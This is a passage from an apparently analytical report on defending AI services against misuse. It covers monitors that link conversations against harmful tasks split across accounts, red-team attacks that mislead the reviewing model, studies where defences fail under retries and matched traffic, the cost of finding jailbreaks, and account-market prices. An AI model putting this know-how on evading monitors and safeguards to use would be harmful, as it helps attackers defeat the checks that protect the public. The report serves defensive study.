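*Results at different thresholds, from Brown and colleagues (2026). The standard monitor judges each conversation by itself.*

With 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor, which links conversations, caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred without adding false blocks. It could instead catch the same 85 per cent of campaigns with fewer than half as many false blocks. It also acted sooner than a standard monitor that caught fewer campaigns, whose slowest detections came after 37 harmful steps. At its 4.30 per cent setting, the stateful monitor's slowest detections came after about 25, though an attacker may still do a lot of damage in that many steps.

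Even a low false-block rate produces many false flags on a large commercial service. At a rate of 1.47 per cent, 10 million benign conversations would produce 147,000 false flags. If the service also faced 100 attack campaigns and caught 66 of them, the monitor would refuse at least one request in more than 2,200 benign conversations for every campaign caught. Reviewing the false flags by hand, at five minutes each, would take 12,250 hours.

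The real detection rate in such traffic could be lower than 66 per cent, because the monitor in the experiment did worse with 100 benign conversations per harmful one than with ten. Brown and colleagues did not test higher ratios, and in the example of 100 campaigns, the ratio could easily exceed 10,000 to one.

### What two months of red-teaming found

Six testers also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and they launched more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities. Brown and colleagues used the results to correct two weaknesses. The monitor sometimes put related attacks in neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, so the final version checks several nearby clusters. It also kept ambiguous conversations in memory too long, which caused false blocks, so the final version ranks the stored evidence and shows the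 reviewing model only the most suspicious examples.

The testers often reused variants of the same attack, even after changing accounts. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag a harmful request. This happened with ordinary jailbreaks too, although the researchers had designed the monitor only for split-up attacks. More activity within a single conversation improved detection at first but then made little difference.

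Attackers save less effort by reusing a method when a monitor recognises its variants, because they must keep finding new methods. The exercise may overstate the monitor's benefit, because testers who lose nothing when caught have less reason than criminals to vary their methods.

Attackers can also target the reviewing model. Testers tried to mislead it with false information in 644 sessions, and the monitor caught 528 (82 per cent). Brown and colleagues concluded that a determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

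### A replay in which the defences fail

A study led by Bowen Sun, who had also led the work on TwinGate, reached a much more pessimistic result in August 2026. It replayed the same 91 programming tasks and 11,393 matched requests as in its calculations, along with a large collection of unrelated traffic. Defences could refuse at most 1 per cent of matched requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones.

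The researchers compared ten policies. One had no defence, and eight were monitors that a service could build, including adapted versions of TwinGate, the online monitor and the cumulative monitor by Yueh-Han and colleagues. The tenth had the unrealistic advantage of information on exactly which piece of a harmful task each request would supply.

The researchers set thresholds on one group of tasks and tested them on others. Some test tasks resembled those used to develop the defences, and others came from families not used in development.

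| Policy | Attack success, familiar kinds of task | Matched requests refused | Attack success, new kinds of task | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted online monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
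| Exact knowledge of the pieces | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

*Selected results with one try per piece, from Sun and colleagues.*

Every policy either let nearly all the attacks through or refused too many matched requests. On familiar tasks, the cumulative monitor stayed within the limits but stopped only about one attack in forty. On new tasks, with the same threshold, it stopped almost all attacks but also refused nearly two-thirds of the matched requests.

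The monitors were hardly more likely to refuse an attacker than a legitimate user who wanted the same thing. Across 1,381 combinations of defence and threshold on the new tasks, the median ratio of the attacker's refusal rate to the legitimate user's was 1.03. Allowing more false blocks helped somewhat on familiar tasks. But even when the researchers raised the limit for matched requests to 10 per cent, attackers succeeded 68 per cent of the time against the best defence.

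### Why the studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from how Sun and colleagues adapted the earlier monitors. Their version of the online monitor used a judge with two billion parameters and showed it the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the matched requests, background material filled those 400 characters, so the judge never received the actual question. Sun and colleagues had planned to test a larger judge but decided it would cost too much.

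The adapted TwinGate had a similar problem, as it read less than 5 per cent of a typical request. After the researchers corrected this, it distinguished requests for pieces of harmful tasks from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.78, but it still couldn't block any attacks within the limits. The failure of the adapted online monitor is weak evidence about the original because the original used a more capable judge and longer inputs.

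These shortcomings don't explain why the policy with exact knowledge also failed. The same study's theorems imply that reading requests more accurately cannot reveal which users will combine their answers.

A more important difference between the tests is the amount of matched benign traffic. The online monitor's test counted security exercises as forbidden and used mostly ordinary software work and web tasks as the harmless background, so a monitor could do well by recognising the subject, even if it would also refuse security professionals. Sun and colleagues varied the amount of matched traffic. With one matched request for each of the attacker's requests, the cumulative monitor held attack success to 40 per cent on new kinds of task. When there were almost twelve matched requests for each attack request, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded against every defence within the limits.

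The studies also differed in the clues monitors had about who was working together. In the online monitor's test, one supervisor created all the pieces of an attack, and because the pieces shared a purpose, they had similarities that clustering could find. Sun and colleagues removed such clues by rotating which of several equivalent requests belonged to the attacker. As in their proof, only the hidden destination of the answers changed.

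Retries widen the gap further. In 2026, Brown and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, so a refused attacker did not try again with another version of the request. In one set of runs by Sun and colleagues, a defence stopped every attack when each piece was allowed one try, but 99 per cent of attacks succeeded when each piece was allowed two.

TwinGate seemed to resist repeated attempts because each failed attempt gave it another example to match. This works when few legitimate users make similar requests. If many do, a threshold strict enough to stop the next attempt also blocks those users. Attackers who adapt to a monitor generally succeed more often than those who don't, but the size of the difference varies greatly between the studies.

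Nobody has published enough data from a real service to show which test is more realistic. Judging this would require knowing how many customers ask for the same pieces as attackers, and which accounts pool their answers.

### Prevention or a higher price

The experiments suggest that monitors can prevent misuse mainly when the attack stays within one conversation, or when at least one of its pieces is something few legitimate users need. When an attacker uses several accounts and asks only for common pieces, the monitors mostly make an attack harder.

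The detection rates give a rough idea of how much more work linking conversations makes for an attacker. Suppose an attacker repeats a whole campaign until one gets through, with the same chance each time. Against the standard monitor, which catches 55 per cent of campaigns, this takes 2.2 campaigns on average. Against the stateful monitor, which catches 65.8 per cent, it takes 2.9, or about a third more.

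The true increase could be larger or smaller. The red-team results suggest that a monitor gets better at catching an attacker who keeps reusing the same method. But an attacker also learns from each refusal and may keep the answers already collected instead of starting over.

A service could make each refusal a bigger setback for an attacker by banning the account, but false blocks limit how readily it can do this. At a false-block rate of 1.47 per cent, an honest user who has 100 conversations would have a 77 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if flags occurred independently. A rule that banned people after one flag would eventually remove most regular customers. A three-flag rule would still ban about 18 per cent of honest users over 100 conversations, and people in fields such as computer security would probably be banned more often.

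An attacker who keeps opening new accounts can keep each one below three flags. The rule would then affect loyal customers most, unless new accounts cost enough that attackers have to reuse them.

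## Measurements of the effort needed to defeat AI safeguards

Monitors that link requests can increase the effort needed to split a task, but an attacker can get the same help in other ways, such as jailbreaking the model and asking for the whole task at once, or using a model with weaker safeguards. Splitting is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than both of these.

Suppose splitting a task costs an attacker $50 in new accounts, and a monitor raises this to $500. If a jailbreak costs $100, the monitor adds only $50 to the attacker's costs, because the attacker will switch to the jailbreak. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 and the attacker can't use another model instead, the monitor adds the full $450. The value of a defence against splitting therefore depends on how much the other routes cost. Researchers have measured the effort needed to jailbreak models in hours of expert time and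 in dollars.

### Hours of expert time

The red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses and records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The first system took 10 minutes to defeat, and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

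Much of that difference may arise because the expert defeated the first system with a publicly known vulnerability but needed a new jailbreak for the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent discovering the vulnerability. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but a shared jailbreak would spare the novice that work.

Xander Davies, who leads the red team, gave two more comparisons in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

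| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological ones, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

*Approximate expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak, from AISI and Davies.*

The last row shows that the same model was easy to jailbreak on one subject and hard on another, so a single figure for a model can mislead. AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against in areas with fewer legitimate uses. This fits the proof by Sun and colleagues that blocking has the smallest downside when few legitimate users want the same thing. But companies have also concentrated their strongest safeguards on biology, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

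More capable models were not much better at resisting attack. Using data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into developing and testing their defences. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

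Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". A few tests on a few systems don't establish a trend. His team has also developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences got better, so attack time could stay the same even as both improve.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for non-biological requests, so companies may have extended their stronger safeguards to hacking. The two figures are only loosely comparable, though, because the models and requests were different. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so computing can replace some of the expert hours.

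### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models from different companies under the same conditions for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers wrote software that assembles candidate jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known methods. They tried 1,000 random candidates on each model and another 500 that experts had put together.

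A candidate counted as universal if it obtained harmful answers to at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in one area. To save money, the researchers first tried each candidate on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining candidates on 24 more requests before running the full test.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
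|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Results from* AI Security Leaderboard*. Each jailbreak is universal in at least one area.*

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a random search needs about 56 candidates on average to find a universal jailbreak, while an expert, whose candidates succeed nearly half the time, needs about two. Against Grok 4.5, expertise reduces the average from 16 to just over one. Expertise didn't help against the other two models.

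The averages of $58 and $278 are the total spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks and can't buy a sixty-third of the search. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

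Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in 50 is universal. The attacker tries each of 50 candidates on eight requests, which takes 400 attempts. Five look promising, and trying each of those on 100 more requests to make sure takes another 500. The total is 900 attempts, or $18. Skipping the quick check and trying all 50 candidates on 100 requests would take 5,000 attempts and cost $100. FAR.AI's full formula also raises the estimate when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea by chance than one of ten different ideas.

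This method gives higher prices. The simple average for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5 is $24, but the estimate for finding a single jailbreak is $206, or $954 without the quick check. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same area, the two estimates are $581 and about $6,200. The models rank in the same order under every method FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any one price.

The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so the low prices don't apply there. Experts had found ten for the previous version of Grok but none for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a $58 attack on Grok that worked in every area, but the full results list no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

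Part of that apparent strength in biology could come from the scoring. FAR.AI used software to judge the answers, and human reviewers found that it had missed 24 per cent of the harmful ones overall and 33 per cent in biology. If the misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67 per cent and fail the test for universality. The misses can't have been quite that even, since the same software recognised the ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok, but some jailbreaks that worked may still have gone uncounted.

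This problem matters less for the two strongest models. In samples of 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, the reviewers' final labels included no harmful answers.

### What the $14,000 figure means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it couldn't calculate the average cost of finding one and used a statistical limit instead. If 3 in 1,000 candidate jailbreaks were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The researchers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 would work, and that a random search would need more than 333 candidates on average. FAR.AI converts a limit of this kind into a cost of at least $14,200.

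The true cost could be far higher, or no such jailbreak may exist. The cost could also be much lower for an attacker who doesn't search at random or who uses other methods. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it describes as powerful but often more expensive.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either OpenAI model it tested, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in AISI's result from May 2026, experts needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from that spring's version of ChatGPT. At $200 an hour, that work would cost $1,200. AISI's experts may not have applied FAR.AI's definition of success, but skilled people can evidently still get past the safeguards of a model that resists a cheap automated search.

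FAR.AI's prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They include the fees for using the models but not labour, the cost of writing the software or any accounts lost to bans. An attacker starting from nothing would pay more than $58 to break Grok 4.5, while one who copied a working jailbreak from a public forum might pay nothing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

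Even taken at face value, $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow in their definition of a novice attacker. It would deter someone hoping to make a few hundred dollars from a scam, but would not by itself stop a person prepared to spend their savings on a weapon.

### Differences between companies since July

Newer models still differ in how easily they can be jailbroken. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this chance for requests about chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon's figure for biological weapons was 6.2 per cent.

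Even these small percentages matter, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about half the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Each success gives the attacker only one answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak provides. The attempts would also leave a record of refusals that the company could use as grounds to close the account.

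Results for a single model can look contradictory because the tests examine different parts of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Yet FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents its figures as evidence that the newer model itself is better trained, whereas an outside tester also has to get past the separate filters around a model. A jailbreak can also work on many requests without reaching FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

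Companies may soon describe jailbreaks more uniformly. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Ease of use is the closest of the three to the effort evasion takes for attackers after the first. AISI's hours and FAR.AI's prices don't measure this, because both count the work of finding a jailbreak.

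### Whether a jailbreak makes the answers worse

A jailbreak is less useful to the attacker if it also makes the model less accurate. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) named this loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax" in a paper with that title. The loss is hard to measure with dangerous questions because few people can check the answers and nobody should test them. The researchers therefore trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke them. All eight types of jailbreak they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent.

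Even a smaller loss could ruin a project that needs several correct answers. If a jailbreak lowered accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, the chance of getting four answers right would fall from 66 to 13 per cent.

But this protection seems to be disappearing. Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that the loss shrinks as models become more capable, and *AI Security Leaderboard* cites their work in arguing that developers can't rely on the loss for safety. AISI likewise found that the information its universal jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have supplied. The loss also depends on the jailbreak, and attackers can choose one that causes little loss.

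If jailbroken answers are nearly as good as ordinary ones, splitting a task is less attractive than jailbreaking wherever a jailbreak is available, because splitting still causes the loss of quality that Brown and colleagues found.

### The price of using another model

An attacker who finds that one company's safeguards take too much effort to defeat can try another company's model or an open-weight model. Removing an open-weight model's guardrails takes little effort, and the developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded.

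Attackers often don't need to alter the model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded against the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, helped with hacking tasks without resistance.

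The main drawback of choosing such a model is lower ability, which researchers express as a time lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in general ability, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The lag seems to be longer in computer security. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's July estimate, which used different tests and slightly older models, was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two estimates overlap,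 so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

How much usefulness an attacker loses by relying on open-weight models depends on how new the needed ability is, as well as on how many months those models lag behind closed ones. Suppose the lag is six months. If closed models first became able to do a certain hacking task eight months ago, an open-weight model has been able to do it for two months, and safeguards on the closed models no longer keep that ability from anyone. If closed models first became able to do it two months ago, an attacker must either defeat their safeguards or wait about four more months. Strong safeguards therefore matter most for new abilities.

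AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. Four months may be enough to repair vulnerable software but is much too short for developing and distributing a new vaccine through ordinary channels. The delay in biology may also differ from both figures, which concern general ability and hacking.

For some tasks, researchers have directly measured the cost of an attacker's alternative to a safeguarded model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Suppose a closed model could do the same work for $400 if it had no safeguards. Once evading its safeguards costs more than $600, a sensible attacker would use GLM-5.3. A safeguard that cost $14,200 to defeat would protect against this attacker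 no better than one that cost $700, unless the attacker expected to reuse the jailbreak many times.

Open-weight models can't replace closed ones for every task. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI institutes tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). For the hardest of those tasks, an attacker may have no open-weight alternative at any price until the next generation is released.

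### What the measurements imply for split-up misuse

None of these tests measured how much effort it takes to split a task. The testers tried to make a model give answers it should refuse, but a model can resist every such attempt and still answer the separate pieces of a harmful task. Good scores on jailbreak tests are therefore weak evidence that a service can resist splitting.

Better protection against jailbreaks may encourage attackers to split harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests. In the 2025 experiments by Brown and colleagues, splitting had its greatest advantage against GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. Few attackers have a reason to split a task when a jailbreak costs $58, but when it costs more than $14,000, splitting may be the cheapest way to misuse the model, and monitors that link requests become much more important.

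The choice between splitting tasks and finding a jailbreak also depends on the number of tasks. An attacker pays once to find a universal jailbreak and can reuse it until the company repairs the flaw, but pays for new accounts each time a task needs splitting. If splitting costs $20 per task, a $206 jailbreak pays for itself by the eleventh task and a $14,200 jailbreak by the 710th. Against a well-defended model, we expect people with a single project to split it and criminals with thousands of victims to look for a jailbreak. If monitors raised the cost of splitting to $200 per task, the $14,200 jailbreak would pay for itself by the 71st task.

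A defence works less well when only one company adopts it, because an attacker can send the whole task to the least protected model that can do it, or combine models as Jones and colleagues did. A company can still reduce misuse of abilities that only its own models have, but only until a less protected model has them too.

To compare the routes properly, testers would need to attempt the same harmful tasks by splitting, by jailbreaking and with the best open-weight model, and record the total time and money each route takes. The paid testing that Clymer and colleagues propose could supply the figures for splitting and jailbreaking. The cost of splitting would depend heavily on the price of new accounts, which is not included in AISI's figures in hours or FAR.AI's figures in dollars.

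## Account prices, rate limits and puzzles in other online services

Spammers and sellers of fake followers needed large numbers of accounts long before chatbots were misused, and a market developed to supply them. Researchers have bought accounts there to measure how much each safeguard adds to the price. Their figures give a rough idea of what separate identities would cost someone splitting a harmful task. They also show why a price that makes spam unprofitable can fail to deter an attacker who needs only a few answers.

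### What a rate limit costs an attacker

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given period. An attacker who reaches the cap can wait or switch to another account, so reaching it costs the attacker at most the price of another account.

Suppose a service limits each account to 100 requests a day. Someone who wants twelve answers can get them in one sitting, but someone who wants a million would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, with a single account. Finishing in ten days would take 1,000 accounts.

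| Daily cap per account | Price of an account | Cost of 12 requests | Cost of a million requests in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $100 |
| 100 | $20 | $20 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $20 | $20 | $200,000 |

*Invented figures, counting only the price of accounts.*

Lowering the daily cap from 100 requests to 10 multiplies a high-volume attacker's bill by ten. An attacker who needs only twelve requests pays nothing extra and finishes the next day, while every customer who needs more than ten answers a day has to use another service.

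An attacker who splits a task may use a new account for each request so that the service can't link the requests. Twelve accounts cost $1.20 at the lower price and $240 at the higher one, with or without a rate limit. For this kind of misuse, the price of an account therefore matters far more than the rate limit.

### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

Many sites make new users solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as reading distorted text, meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. Some services get round this by paying people to solve the puzzles. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues sent puzzles from popular websites to eight of these services over about five months, usually one every five minutes. They also signed up as workers on two sites that recruit solvers, and interviewed the owner of a solving service.

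The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. A typical answer took 14 seconds, and seven of the eight services got between 86 and 89 per cent right. Competition had pushed workers' pay down from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to about 75 cents.

Software was worse than people at solving CAPTCHAs. One program solved 30 per cent of a popular CAPTCHA's older puzzles and 18 per cent of its newer ones, and then the supplier changed the puzzle again. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and had 30 per cent accuracy would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than human workers. A website could change its puzzle long before then. People's advantage over software depended on computers being bad at reading distorted text in 2010, and it has probably disappeared now that AI models read images well.

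Changing the puzzle gave less protection against human solvers. In December 2009, Microsoft began asking visitors to one of its sites to tell cats from dogs in pictures. About five weeks later, one service was selling solutions for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price.

CAPTCHAs still had some value, because each spam message earns little. Motoyama and colleagues used an earlier estimate that one message advertising medicines brought in about a thousandth of a cent. At that rate, if solving the CAPTCHA for a new email account costs a tenth of a cent, the spammer must send 100 messages to recover the money. An email provider that closes the account after 50 messages therefore makes the spammer lose money.

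The researchers warn that the estimate comes from a single study of a different way of sending spam, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure. A provider can be slow to act as long as it acts before the account earns back what it cost. An AI service doesn't have that time if the first answer is worth more to the attacker than the account cost.

### Buying accounts in bulk

Attackers can buy accounts instead of registering them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. Sellers delivered 90 per cent of orders within three days, and none of the sellers the researchers followed for long raised its price by more than 3 cents.

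The researchers used the purchases to estimate the effect of individual safeguards. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without, so email confirmation raised the price by 56 per cent. CAPTCHAs stopped 92 per cent of the sellers' registration attempts that triggered one, but the sellers kept trying and registered thousands of accounts.

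Thomas and colleagues then looked for patterns in how the sellers named and registered their accounts. They found several million accounts that matched, and Twitter suspended an estimated 95 per cent of all the accounts the 27 sellers had registered. For every million suspensions, about 58 legitimate users lost their accounts by mistake. The method was this accurate because the sellers' software left the same traces on thousands of accounts. Someone who opens a dozen accounts by hand might not leave such traces.

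Immediately after the suspensions, the researchers ordered another 14,067 accounts, and 90 per cent of them did not work on delivery. Two weeks later the figure was 54 per cent. The sellers had barely changed their prices, but buyers were getting fewer working accounts for their money. At 4 cents per account, and unless the seller replaced those that failed, each working account would have cost 40 cents just after the suspensions, about a tenfold increase, but only about 9 cents two weeks later.

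Sellers could also cheat buyers. One seller tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times, and someone else later logged in to about a tenth of the accounts the researchers had bought. An attacker who unknowingly shares an account with a spammer may lose it because of the spammer's activity.

### Phone numbers as the scarce ingredient

A service can make accounts more expensive by requiring something harder to get than an email address. Google's *Verify your account* explains that the company limits how many accounts people can create with each phone number. This works like a rate limit on registration, and getting past it costs as much as another phone number.

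Phone verification can make accounts much more expensive. In 2013, Thomas and colleagues found that phone-verified accounts on other services cost up to 150 times as much as unverified Twitter accounts. *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014), by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, examined how well phone-verified accounts kept their high price. The researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and also examined a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse.

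Thomas and colleagues found prices between $85 and $500 per thousand phone-verified accounts, or roughly 9 to 50 cents each. The price depended on the cheapest phone numbers sellers could get. During the study, it fell by 30 to 40 per cent across the market as sellers made heavy use of free internet phone numbers. It returned to its earlier level after Google blocked some of these numbers and allowed others to verify only one account each.

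Google could not reject every phone company that abusers used without shutting out many honest people. Of the eight companies that supplied the most numbers for abusive accounts, seven had 91 to 99 per cent legitimate registrations, and the eighth, an internet phone company, had 41 per cent. Limits on each number were therefore more practical.

The 2014 study also suggests that AI companies could test their own defences by regularly buying fake accounts for their services. A sudden fall in the price would be a sign that someone had found a cheaper way past those defences. Schechter similarly proposed measuring security by the price of a break-in.

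The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index provides more recent prices. It tracks the daily price of passing a text-message check in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*. The buyer pays for temporary use of a phone number that receives the code. The Star reported in *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) that the researchers collected a year of prices from four sellers and checked some of them by creating accounts.

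Phone verification cost an average of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). This is not the full price of an account, because the platform may still block it and the buyer may need other things, such as an email address. Phone verification was no more expensive than in 2013, despite twelve years of efforts against fake accounts. Thomas and colleagues then saw it advertised at 10 to 15 cents each in bulk and 25 cents in smaller orders.

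A higher account price doesn't always mean better protection. The Cambridge researchers studied eight platforms in the run-up to 61 national elections and found that account prices rose. Demand from people who want to influence an election can raise prices even if the platforms have changed nothing.

Stricter identity checks have also created a market for accounts that have passed them. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes one site offering TikTok accounts that had supposedly passed China's real-name registration. Another offered trusted accounts for buying Google ads, for up to €300. These are sellers' claims, which the 2013 study gives reason to doubt. But if they are even partly true, attackers can buy identities that a service has already checked, though at a much higher price than a text message.

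### Paying with computing time

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that email senders spend computing time on each message instead of paying a fee. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle, and the recipient would accept only messages that came with a solution. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly bother someone sending ten messages, but it would slow down a spammer sending millions. Such schemes are called proof-of-work.

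Adam Back's hashcash is the best-known puzzle of this kind. It uses a hash, a string of digits calculated from a text that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The sender must find a text whose hash begins with a certain number of zeros, which requires trying one text after another. In binary, each extra zero doubles the average number of tries. Twenty zeros take about a million tries, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation. The text includes the recipient's address and the time, so a spammer cannot reuse it.

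Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most a dollar a day to run, and that spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message. A computer sending 20,000 messages a day would just cover its costs, and a puzzle that takes 4.3 seconds per message would limit it to that number.

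But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and many advertisers made enough profit to pay that price again. After allowing for the higher price and the spammer's own pay, Laurie and Clayton concluded that the limit would have to be 2,000 messages a day, or 43 seconds of computing per message. That is about 33 times the 60 or so legitimate messages that the average computer sent each day. The gap shrinks to about eight times because spammers can buy computers that solve puzzles up to four times faster than other people's.

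Spammers can also hijack computers and pay nothing for them. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked computers. To reduce spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email, the puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds per message, which would limit each computer to 250 messages a day.

The researchers compared these limits with records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider on one weekday. Most customers sent few messages, but a small number sent many. People tended to turn on their computers and send several messages at once, while a spammer's computer could work all day and night. Measured by the hour, the limit for hijacked computers would have inconvenienced 13 per cent of legitimate users, and the looser limit would have inconvenienced 5 per cent. Both figures assume that mailing lists would be exempt.

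Supporters of proof-of-work proposed requiring more work from some senders than from others. Back pointed out that senders could solve a puzzle only when writing to someone for the first time. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this might change the calculation but would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested giving puzzles only to senders whose messages looked like spam.

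Another proposal, by Camp and Liu, based a puzzle's difficulty on the computer's reputation. According to CircleID, this could work for email because most computers never send any directly, and when a new one starts, the chance that it is sending spam is over 95 per cent. A service can therefore treat newcomers harshly without hurting many honest people. Nobody has shown anything similar for new accounts at AI companies, where most newcomers are presumably ordinary customers. Harder puzzles for suspicious requests wouldn't help much either if the pieces of a harmful task look the same as legitimate questions.

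Dziedzic and colleagues adapted proof-of-work to machine-learning services in 2022 to make it harder to copy a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Their puzzles get harder as a user's questions reveal more about the model. This suits model copying because an attacker needs many more informative answers than most customers do. Someone who wants a few facts about chemistry doesn't need to learn how the model works, so their puzzles could stay easy.

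Even if every request requires an equally hard puzzle, heavy users are delayed more than light ones. If each puzzle takes ten seconds of computing, twelve requests take two minutes and a million take about 116 days on one computer. But an attacker can rent more computers. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents an hour per computer, the million puzzles would cost about $139, while every honest user would wait ten seconds for each answer.

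### Where spammers could not easily switch

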